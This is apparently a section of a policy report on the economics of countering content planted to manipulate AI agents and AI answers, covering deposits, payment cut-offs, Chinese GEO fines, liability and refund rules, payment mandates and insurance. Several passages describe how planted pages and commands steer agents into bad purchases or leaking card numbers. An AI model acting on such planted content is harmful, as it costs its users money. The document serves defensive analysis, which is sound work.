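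The provider would also need someone else to hold the money. If it kept forfeited deposits, it would gain from rejecting honest sellers. Charging a fee would also give it a reason to admit dishonest ones. An independent body could decide disputes and use the forfeited money to pay for checks.

The marketplace should charge sellers rather than reviewers, because sellers benefit from fake reviews, and even a small fee would drive away many honest reviewers, who usually earn nothing. In the earlier marketplace example, fake reviews bring dishonest sellers a total of $200,000 and cost them $100,000. If there are 100 such sellers, each makes a profit of $1,000, and a $5,000 deposit from each would remove that profit if the marketplace caught more than one in five of them. The marketplace already knows its sellers and handles their money, so it avoids most of Levine's practical objections. It would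 still need evidence that the seller had ordered the reviews. Otherwise, a competitor could post obvious fakes to make the seller lose the deposit.

Deposits would probably work best in tool registries, the catalogues from which agents or their operators install software. A registry can inspect every tool before listing it, most developers publish only a few, and a malicious tool can do enough harm to justify a careful check. The registry could collect a deposit with a developer's first submission and return it if several months passed without a confirmed complaint. Volunteers who write free tools would need a way to be exempted, such as having established developers vouch for them.

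A test that only a language model can pass would be a much weaker barrier. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes such tests to keep simple scripts from flooding services built for agents. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly. Each answer took an average of 1,647 tokens, or about a third of a cent at $2 per million tokens. The test could stop simple scripts, but an attacker who already uses a language model to write planted tools would pass it for less than the cost of checking one of those tools.

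## Cutting off payment and penalising those who sell manipulation

Banks already take a kind of deposit from sellers they consider risky. They hold back part of the seller's card payments for several months to cover possible refunds, and a seller whose account is closed for fraud can lose that money. A fraudster can send another million messages almost for free, but opening a new account takes time, paperwork and a willing bank. Closing the account can therefore disrupt the fraud more than filtering the messages does, and cost less.

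### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the scarcest part of the spam business. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion links from spam and followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They recorded who provided the domain names and servers, then placed more than 100 orders and worked with their card issuer to find out which banks received the money.

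Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This figure is based on the volume of spam, not on sales, and assumes that a seller used the same bank for all its websites. The researchers kept ordering from the main sellers for another four months and found only one new bank.

Domain names looked fairly concentrated too, but sellers could replace them much more easily.

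| Part of the business | Largest suppliers | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One company registered almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk, with about 900 companies to choose from |
| Web servers | One company hosted just over 10% | Hijacked computers from $5 per thousand, or rented servers from $30 a month |
| Bank accounts | Three banks handled over 95% | Days or weeks, plus setup fees and money held back |

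Levchenko and colleagues judge an intervention by comparing its cost to the defender with its cost to the business, including the sales lost while the business finds a replacement. Suppose a shop takes $10,000 a day. It loses about $70 in sales if it replaces a blocked domain in ten minutes, but $140,000 if it can't accept cards for two weeks.

Pressuring the three banks would have been slow, and the sales may have been legal in the countries where the banks operated. Levchenko and colleagues instead proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could use test purchases to update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

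### What sellers did when their accounts closed

Brands and card networks soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit from a website and report the purchase to the card network, which traced the seller's bank and threatened to fine the bank unless it acted. In June 2011 Visa also classified online pharmacies as high-risk and introduced heavier fines.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results by following 40 "affiliate programmes" (businesses that run online shops and pay spammers a commission) and completing 429 orders over two years. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

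Complaints mostly led sellers to switch banks. When an account went out of use without a complaint, the researchers' next order went through the same bank in 36% of cases. After a complaint, this fell to about a tenth, and 69% of the next orders went through a different bank. The share of cases in which the researchers could no longer buy anything rose only slightly, from 18% to 21%. For software it rose from 18% to 38%, but for medicines it fell from 18% to 13%. These percentages are rough because only 48 of the accounts had received complaints.

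Changing banks was expensive because a seller lost sales while looking for a new one and often forfeited more than $1 million in withheld funds. The campaign against software sellers did the most damage because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and complained about each new account. Participants in Russian-language forums soon reported that the programmes selling software had closed. Complaints about medicines were less thorough and the business was more profitable, though one spammer still wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

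The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- Some tried to identify investigators by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. After one programme began to demand photo identification, a spammer said that only about 10% of their orders went through.
- Two software programmes kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell other pirated software.
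- Many pharmacies disguised their payments. About 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop.
- One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

Some software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success. A seller might do better with cryptocurrency today, particularly if an agent can pay with it and the user never has to learn how. An operator can keep payment a bottleneck for sellers by letting its agents pay only by methods that allow refunds.

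A fraudulent seller who reaches buyers through planted content has the same weakness. In the password manager example, suppose the $7,440 of sales comes in evenly over 90 days and the bank holds back 10%. If a complaint closes the account after 30 days, the seller has made $2,480 in sales and loses the $248 held back, so the profit falls from $5,320 to $112. An investigator could begin the complaint with a single $30 purchase. But somebody would have to prove that the password manager was worthless, whereas the brand owners only had to show that a product was counterfeit.

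### What is scarce in the trade in planted content

Closing the seller's account does not stop a vendor that plants pages for clients with real products. To stop that vendor, a defender has to target another part of the trade that is hard to replace.

| Part of the trade | How easily attackers can replace it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| GEO vendors | Easily | Courts and regulators |
| Social media accounts | Easily, at a price | The platforms |
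| Online marketplaces that list GEO services | Fairly easily, by selling directly to clients | The marketplaces |
| Sites that sell space for articles | Easily for small sites, less so for sites that models trust | Search engines and AI providers |
| A fraudulent seller's payment account | With difficulty | Banks and card networks |

Vendors are a poor target for penalties because a new one needs little more than a language model and somewhere to publish. Gu (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, found GEO packages on sale for 9.9 yuan (about $1.50) to several thousand yuan. Payment companies can't easily single out fraudulent GEO agencies, because honest ones receive the same kind of payment for what looks like the same service.

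Account sellers are more exposed, since they depend on a few large platforms. Google (2015) raised the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40% after studying how criminals registered them in bulk. The same increase would bring the $2 account in the earlier quota example to $2.60–$2.80. This would add about three cents to the cost of each review if the account publishes 24 before a ban, but 60 to 80 cents if the platform bans it after one. Raising the price of accounts therefore works best when combined with fast bans.

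Space on sites that models trust is probably the scarcest thing an attacker has to buy. One vendor told Beijing Youth Daily, for *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), that it pays industry and local news sites, to which models give more weight. It said it uses accounts on large web portals when it needs volume or when a news site would reject the text. An official of the China Advertising Association says in the same article that DeepSeek now ranks government sites, central media and companies' registered websites first, uses licensed local and industry media as supporting evidence, and treats accounts without a news licence as high-risk.

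A ranking like this could push attackers from free accounts to paid sites, and the more they pay per item, the fewer items an operator has to check. But some trusted sites sell space, and the ranking puts independent reviewers at a disadvantage. Chinese media experts now want an official list of sources that models should prefer, which would benefit established media companies.

Some campaigns don't depend on any purchase that a defender could block. *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025) describes First Page Sage, a marketing company that ChatGPT named among the best in its field. ChatGPT's source was the company's own website, where First Page Sage argues on about 70 pages that it is the best choice in various industries. The company doesn't need to hire a vendor or pay for articles, and a bank has no reason to close its account.

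State campaigns such as the Pravda network don't depend on customers' card payments either. A government can impose sanctions on a contractor or seize domains, but judging by Levchenko and colleagues' figures, a website would soon return at another address. The bottleneck for such campaigns, and for companies that promote themselves, is the AI system, because a few providers decide which pages most agents see and can ignore a page no matter who paid for it.

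### Chinese penalties in 2026

In the best-known Chinese case, two companies ran a writing tool that generated fake personal recommendations in the style of a large social media platform and encouraged users to post them there. The platform sued, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the companies to pay it 100,000 yuan ($14,723), according to *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026).

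The companies argued that they provided a neutral tool. An assistant judge replied that even if the technology was neutral, its application was not, and that what matters is where, how and on whom people use it. The court held that the platform had a legally protected interest in the collection of genuine recommendations it had spent years building. It also found that the companies had failed to take reasonable care in designing and running the tool, according to EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*.

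The ruling matters more as a precedent than as a financial penalty. Memberships cost 40 to 168 yuan, so selling between about 600 and 2,500 would cover the payment. If users published 100,000 posts with the tool, the payment comes to one yuan per post. The money went to the platform, not to people who had bought something because of a fake recommendation.

Regulators have also fined GEO vendors. IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small vendor 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) in a case announced in October. The vendor had tested models to learn which content they favoured, then invented industry ratings and posted them on several platforms. In June a Beijing regulator fined another vendor the same amount for publishing an invented market share of 49% and an invented score of 99.6 on its own website.

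The penalty term P in the inspection game depends on the chance of a fine as well as its size. Suppose a vendor has 50 clients who each pay 3,600 yuan a quarter, the lowest price found on Chinese shopping sites, for a yearly income of 720,000 yuan. If one such vendor in 20 is fined 50,000 yuan each year, the average cost per vendor is 2,500 yuan, or about 0.3% of income. A vendor certain to be fined would still lose only about 7%. The same fine would take roughly a year's income from a vendor with three or four clients.

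In late April the country's internet regulator began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, including the poisoning of AI data. By early September authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals also cover violent and vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to children. Xinhua gives no separate figure for planted content, which could be a small part of the total.

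If each item cost one cent to write, attackers could rewrite all 5.61 million for about $56,000. At $2 each, 49,000 new accounts would cost $98,000. Removal hurts attackers more when they have paid for placement or spent years building an account's reputation. The campaign may also have a longer effect because the platforms improved their detection systems and vetting of apps.

### Standards written by the industry

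Chinese trade bodies have also published voluntary GEO standards. The first came out in Chongqing on 25 June. It covers six areas, from technical requirements to measuring results, and sorts violations into ordinary, serious and major, according to *共筑AI营销合规新生态* (今日热点网, 2026), a promotional article about a vendor that helped to draft the standard. An advertising association launched another in Shanghai on 16 October, which *深演智能参编首份GEO团体标准* (Jiemian News, 2026) also calls the first.

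Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, recommends that Western marketers borrow from the Chinese standards, which cover metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation. Such rules can protect clients who would otherwise have to trust a vendor's promises. Gu points out that a model's answer changes with the wording of the question and the user's account, so a vendor that guarantees a place in the top three is promising a result it can't control. A standard could specify how many times to ask each question, and on which models, before the client pays.

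Standards do less for the users who read the answers. A fraudulent vendor can ignore a voluntary rule, and a client who wants false rankings will not insist on it. The vendors who helped draft the standards also have a commercial reason to make cheaper competitors look disreputable, even honest ones. One scientist who helped write the June standard said clients share the blame, because their demands for quick results push vendors to break the rules.

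### Where optimisation ends and fraud begins

Chinese lawyers broadly agree that existing law covers invented rankings and reviews. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) lists the laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights. The lawyers disagree about whether existing law also covers companies that influence AI answers without lying outright.

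Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the only test is whether the content is untrue. This rule is fairly easy to apply and lets honest companies publish as much as they like. But it would also let a vendor post a hundred accurate articles about a wristband's light weight and none about its poor battery, until models treat the wristband as the best on the market.

The competition law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, propose a broader test. They accept that repeating accurate information is not illegal in itself, but would also ask whether readers can recognise the material as advertising and whether the campaign as a whole misleads them. This test would catch the wristband vendor, but it is much harder to apply, because all advertising is selective and a regulator would have to decide how much a company may leave out.

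Manipulation is also hard to prove. A single article may look like ordinary publicity, and the coordination shows only when the articles are read together. And because models give different answers to the same question, a false recommendation may have vanished by the time an investigator looks. Chen and Zhu argue that regulators can often avoid this problem, because to punish a false ranking they need to prove only that the company published it, not that an AI system repeated it or a customer believed it.

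Proving that a company disrupted an AI service is harder than proving false advertising. According to IT Home, the Beijing regulator thought the vendor's invented market share had interfered with the normal operation of AI search. Chen and Zhu write that a model's use of false information does not necessarily count as interference in the legal sense, and that investigators would need repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor published. They therefore want vendors and their clients to keep such records. A false advertising charge, however, cannot be used against a campaign built entirely from accurate statements.

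### Fake-review rules and search policies in America and Europe

American and European regulators can use laws that predate most planted content. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. The invented customer feedback about the Apollo-9 would probably break this rule. A company that ranks itself first on a website under its own name would not break it, but general law on deceptive advertising still applies to any false claims the company makes.

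In 2025, the FTC could seek up to $53,088 for each knowing violation. In the earlier marketplace example, each dishonest seller makes $1,000 in profit. If a seller had more than a 1.9% chance of receiving one maximum penalty, the expected profit would be gone. But courts can impose much less than the maximum, and collecting from a seller abroad is difficult.

The FTC has retreated from punishing toolmakers. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate reviews, alleging that some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of them. The resulting order barred Rytr from offering a review-generation service, but in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside as an undue burden on AI innovation. The Hangzhou court reached nearly the opposite result a few months later. Differences between the cases may partly explain this, since the Chinese tool imitated one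 platform and encouraged users to post there.

The European Union has banned fake consumer reviews since 2022 and requires sites that show reviews to explain whether and how they check them. Britain introduced its own ban in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. None of these rules was written for AI answers, and the Chinese fines are the clearest enforcement cases of 2026 involving them.

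Search engines can act without going to court. In March 2024 Google extended its spam policies to cover pages mass-produced mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. The policies also cover articles that outsiders place on an established site to exploit its ranking. Google can demote or remove offending pages, which keeps them away from agents that rely on its search results.

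Demoting a site that sells space can cost its owner far more than the site earns from one planted article. If the site publishes 300 paid articles a day at 60 yuan each, its daily income is 18,000 yuan (about $2,650). Once search engines and models stop using the site, attackers have no reason to buy space on it. The owner can start again under a new domain, but the new site will lack the history that made the old one valuable.

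Such policies can also harm honest publishers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. Many news sites rely on such content for income.

### Prices and volumes since March 2026

There is little sign that Chinese enforcement has made planted content more expensive. Around the time of the March broadcast about the Apollo-9, three months of GEO cost at least 3,600 yuan on shopping sites. Song and Wang (2026), who interviewed nine vendors for *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, wrote in April that a place in an AI answer might cost a client 2,000 yuan, and that low-quality articles on small sites and accounts cost between a dozen and several dozen yuan each. The lowest price in Gu's June range was 9.9 yuan. These prices are for different services, so they do not prove that the trade became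 cheaper, but a serious shortage of vendors or space would probably have eliminated the cheapest offers.

Demand seems to have held up as well. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had never disappeared and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Many vendors had changed only their wording, offering "source management" instead of promising to influence models' answers. In September Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) reported that fraudulent GEO was still rampant and that about 70% of medium and large companies included GEO in their marketing budgets. A lot of that spending is presumably on honest work.

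Most of the penalties are too recent to judge. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance notes that a similar broadcast about targeted advertising a decade ago led to enforcement and changes in the law from roughly 2016 to 2019. To measure the effect this time, researchers would have to check the price of the same package every few months and ask models the same questions to see how long the client's name stays in the answers. McCoy and colleagues could see sales fall after the software complaints because they kept placing orders throughout the campaign.

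## Moving the loss: liability, refunds and insurance

Fines and closed accounts hurt the people who sell manipulation but rarely compensate its victims. The 100,000 yuan in the Hangzhou case, for example, went to the platform. Liability and refund rules determine who bears the loss, and therefore who has a reason to prevent future losses.

### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then pay for prevention as long as it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. In a fraud, the law usually can't make the fraudster pay, because fraudsters disappear, so it has to choose which of the remaining parties bears the loss.

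Suppose a user asks an agent to book a holiday flat. The agent relies on a planted page and pays $600 for a flat that doesn't exist. If this happens once in 1,000 bookings, the average loss is 60 cents per booking. Five parties could have done something to prevent the loss.

| Party | Possible precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| User | Spend ten minutes looking into the seller | About $4 per booking |
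| Operator | Check the page before the agent relies on it | About 18 cents per check |
| Model provider | Train the model to doubt unsupported claims | High, but shared across millions of tasks |
| Site that sold the space | Check the article and refuse it | About 18 cents, plus the $4 to $13 fee it gives up |
| Payment firm | Delay or block payments to suspicious accounts | Low per payment, but it also delays honest ones |

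The user would spend $4 to avoid an average loss of 60 cents. The operator would spend 18 cents to prevent 54 cents of losses, if the check catches 90% of such pages. The site could protect every later reader with a single check, but the fraudster can move to another site. The payment firm can't see the planted page, but it may already have complaints from earlier victims.

Calabresi's principle is harder to apply when several parties must each take care. Suppose half of these frauds, and five in six of those the operator's check misses, depend on a bank transfer. The user can stop the bank-transfer frauds by telling the agent never to pay strangers that way, which costs an average of three cents per booking in missed offers.

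| Who takes care | Average loss | Cost of care | Total per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 cents | 0 | 60 cents |
| User only | 30 cents | 3 cents | 33 cents |
| Operator only | 6 cents | 18 cents | 24 cents |
| Both | 1 cent | 21 cents | 22 cents |

The total cost is 24 cents if the operator pays for every loss, because users then have no reason to take precautions, and 33 cents if users pay, because the operator then skips its checks. Splitting each loss equally does no better than making the operator pay, because a user would have to spend three cents on precautions to save themselves 2.5 cents.

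If the operator pays except when the user was careless, both sides take care. The user then spends three cents to avoid a loss of six, and the operator spends 18 to avoid a loss of 29. But somebody has to decide what counts as careless, and disputes over that could easily cost more than the two cents per booking the rule saves.

### When the user's own agent makes the payment

American law protects bank customers well against thieves. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains the limits for a lost or stolen debit card. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. One who takes longer may owe up to $500. If the customer hasn't reported the problem 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, their liability for later transfers is unlimited. The bank can't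 charge more because the customer was careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card.

Credit card customers typically owe at most $50 for unauthorised payments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But a payment by the user's own agent is usually authorised. An official comment in the Code of Federal Regulations (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*) covers customers who give someone else, such as a family member, a card and permission to use it. If that person spends more than agreed, the customer is liable until they tell the bank to stop.

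*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI agents and describes the legal position between user and bank as largely settled. But the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American banks, lists the treatment of agents among potential gaps in the law.

Goodwin's analysis suggests that the fate of the $600 depends mainly on how the agent paid.

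| Payment method | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Credit card | The seller, or its bank if the seller has vanished, because the user can dispute a purchase that never arrived |
| Debit card or bank transfer | The user, unless the card network's own rules help |
| Wire transfer | The user, if the bank followed an agreed security procedure |

The user may be better off when the attack is more blatant. If a planted command makes the agent give the card number to a thief, who then uses it, the payment is probably unauthorised and the $50 limit on the user's liability applies. If a false claim leads the agent to make the payment, the limit probably doesn't apply.

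Credit card disputes also do little about honest-looking sellers with mediocre products. A wristband that arrives on time and matches its listing gives the user weak grounds for a dispute, even if planted reviews were the only reason the agent chose it. Meanwhile, users who just dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to report a failed delivery. Goodwin warns that merchants bear the cost of such disputes and can lose their payment accounts if they face too many.

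### What the operator owes

The law is much less clear on whether the user can recover the money from the operator. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user might argue that any sensible person would have ruled this out. A court would have to look at what the user asked for and what records exist.

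A Canadian case about a chatbot offers some guidance. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

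In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline was negligent, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and said customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

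The ruling suggests that an operator can't escape liability by blaming its agent, but it offers limited help to victims of planted content. Air Canada was giving information about its own fares and could easily have checked the answer. An operator whose agent repeats a stranger's claim about a flat could argue that it took reasonable care and still missed the lie. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

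Contracts may limit what users can recover. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's contractual defence partly because the airline never produced the relevant terms. AI companies can usually produce theirs. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a clause, a subscriber who pays $240 a year could recover at most $240 of the $600, and a free user at most $100.

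European Union law will prevent companies from using such clauses against some claims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on defective products to count software as a product, and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and its liability isn't reduced because somebody else, such as the author of a planted page, also contributed to the harm.

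But the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It explicitly excludes pure economic loss, so it doesn't cover the $600. If a planted page led an agent to install software that erased a family's photographs, the family might have a claim, but they would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing knowledge.

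Agents already on sale fall under the older rules until they receive a substantial update, which counts as a new product. Most agents change often enough that the exemption may not last long.

### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund customers tricked by fraudsters into making domestic bank transfers. The victim can get back up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the firms that sent and received the money each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 or refuse claims from people who were not cautious enough, with exceptions for vulnerable customers. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to crypto exchanges or disputes about the quality of goods.

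Requiring the receiving firm to pay half is the larger change. That firm holds the fraudster's account and can close it, but it generally paid nothing before. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out what happened in the first year.

| Measure | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams by bank transfer | 2023 average | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
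| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on international scam payments, outside the rule | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |

The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics compared how much different firms improved. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. One would expect this if the rule worked, because the first group had the most to lose. Some of the difference may be chance, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next.

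Payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. If the rule caused the whole fall in fraud, they spent 60 to 77 pence to prevent each pound of losses, for a net benefit of £17–29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report, and subtracted £39 million for the increase in international scams, assuming the rule had caused all of it. The result ranged from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still judged the result positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

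Critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026) call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism" that doesn't stop scams at their source. They have a point, because online platforms and telecoms companies, where much of the fraud begins, pay none of the refunds. Banks may be able to stop the payment at the lowest cost, but someone else may be able to prevent the lie that led to it more cheaply than banks can.

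The British rule might not cover a deceived agent. It applies only if someone deceives or persuades the consumer into authorising the payment. A bank could argue that the fraudster deceived only the agent, and that the consumer just asked for a flat.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that people had taken less care because they could get their money back, although economists would expect them to. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the fraud. In the first quarter of 2026, firms rejected about 2% of claims for lack of caution, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) also sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious.

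This is a fairly weak test of whether refunds make people careless, because in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed. Rejected claims are also a poor measure of carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of caution is hard to enforce even when they think a customer broke it. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in cheap purchases, where people might be most tempted to take a risk. Part of that increase could also have come from fraudsters splitting one theft into several small payments.

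Users of AI agents may respond more strongly if companies advertise refunds to win customers. But many users already take little care, since agents appeal to them by doing the looking for them. In the booking example, careless users add only two cents to the total cost, while a careless operator adds 11 cents. Most of the benefit of a refund rule would come from its effect on operators.

### Signed records of what the user asked for

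Card networks and Google have introduced standards that record what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google's is AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

1. The user approves a set of limits, such as a flat in Lisbon for under $700, on a screen that no language model controls. These go into a digitally signed record called a mandate.
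2. The agent chooses a flat, and the seller signs the exact order.
3. The agent signs the order with its own key and sends it along with the user's limits.
4. The seller checks that the order fits the limits, and the companies handling the payment check it too. They return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the exact order instead. The digital signatures make it very hard to change the order afterwards without detection.

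Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a way to know that an agent did what the user asked and nothing more. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps merchants tell genuine agents from malicious bots. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa also released rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records.

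These records work best against an agent that exceeds its instructions. If a planted command told the agent to spend $900 on gift cards, the order would not fit the user's limits and the payment should fail. The fictional flat passes every check because it is listed in Lisbon for $600. The seller's signature on the order would help the user prove that the flat never existed, but the same record would help the operator argue that its agent did exactly what the user allowed.

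AP2 doesn't require a record of the pages that led the agent to choose that seller. Without one, it would be hard to show that planted content caused the loss or that the operator ignored an obvious warning. AP2 also leaves the procedure for settling disputes to others. Chargebacks911, a company that sells dispute services, told The Paypers that the industry is introducing agent payments without working out who is liable when they go wrong. It has a commercial reason to say so, but Goodwin also considers liability between user and operator an open question.

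American Express has promised to take on some of the losses. In *The next generation of commerce* (2026), the company announced a future benefit that will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's verified instructions. It is unclear whether an agent's reliance on a well-made planted page would count as an error. The promise may cost American Express little for now, since Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the April announcement that relatively few people let agents buy things for them.

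### If operators had to pay

An operator that must refund every bad purchase might stop its agents from reading unfamiliar sites. Suppose a small, unknown seller offers a flat that saves the user $20, and the operator earns 20 cents from the booking. The offer is worth the risk to the user and operator together if the chance of losing the $600 is below about one in 30. But an operator that bears the whole loss and gets only the 20 cents will exclude the seller unless the chance is below one in 3,000, a standard that many honest newcomers would fail to meet.

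The operator could avoid this by charging for the risk, for example by letting users pay more for a booking with a refund guarantee. In Britain, firms added checks and delays mainly to risky payments, such as transfers to crypto exchanges, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that people used bank transfers less. But an operator whose agent is too cautious is less likely to lose customers than a bank that blocks too many payments, because users never see the cheap flats that the agent ignored.

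Small firms may also leave the market if they can't afford the refunds. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the British regulator found no evidence of this. But the evaluation covered only a year, and the cost was uneven, with changes in annual refund bills ranging from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. Small AI operators could be more vulnerable than small banks, because a single flaw in a model can affect all their users at once.

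### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make such losses manageable for a small operator, but American insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording appears in most American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover from general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). Some insurers go further with "absolute" exclusions that apply whenever a company uses or develops AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

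Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions. As companies renew their policies, it should become clearer how many insurers will apply the exclusions.

The exclusions would make little difference to the $600 loss, because general liability policies don't normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. They matter more for the security expert in the earlier example, who was falsely quoted on the planted pages as endorsing a password manager. Personal and advertising injury coverage usually includes defamation, so with the exclusions, an operator whose agent repeated the quotation might have to pay the expert's claim itself.

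Dedicated AI insurance may fill part of the gap. The law firm Fenwick compares the change to cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded hacking from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it.

Planted content is awkward to insure because so many agents share the same models. Suppose an operator handles a million bookings a year and normally loses $600,000 of that year's revenue to fraud. If a new trick fools its agent in 2% of bookings for one week, the extra losses come to about $231,000. An insurer with ten such clients, all using the same model, would face about $2.3 million in claims that week, and adding more clients that use the same model would not spread the risk.

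An insurer could still improve incentives by charging careful operators less. In the booking example, an operator that checks pages would cost the insurer 54 cents less per booking than one that doesn't, which is three times the 18 cents the check costs. To offer that discount, the insurer would have to know how often each operator's agents act on planted pages and how well its checks work.

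## Sharing the cost of checking: provenance, reputation and audits

An operator that has to cover its users' losses has good reason to check pages, but it may pay to repeat a check that another operator made an hour earlier. Once somebody has established that a page is false, any number of agents can use the verdict without using it up. Verdicts are also easy to pass on, so it is hard to withhold them from people who haven't paid. Economists call a good with both properties a public good.

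The table shows the cost per agent of an 18-cent automated check, and of an hour of an expert's time at $100, for different numbers of agents using the result.

| Agents sharing the check | Automated check, per agent | Expert check, per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 cents | $100 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 million | 0.000018 cents | 0.01 cents |

Sharing therefore makes much more thorough checks affordable. A real service would also have to store verdicts and answer queries. If it checked a million pages a year for $180,000, spent another $1 million on running costs and answered a billion queries, each answer would cost about 0.12 cents, roughly 150 times less than the 18 cents an agent would spend checking a page alone. The saving disappears for pages that only one agent reads, and an attacker can cheaply write a new page for every question. Attackers have more difficulty escaping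 a verdict on a publisher or a recurring claim.

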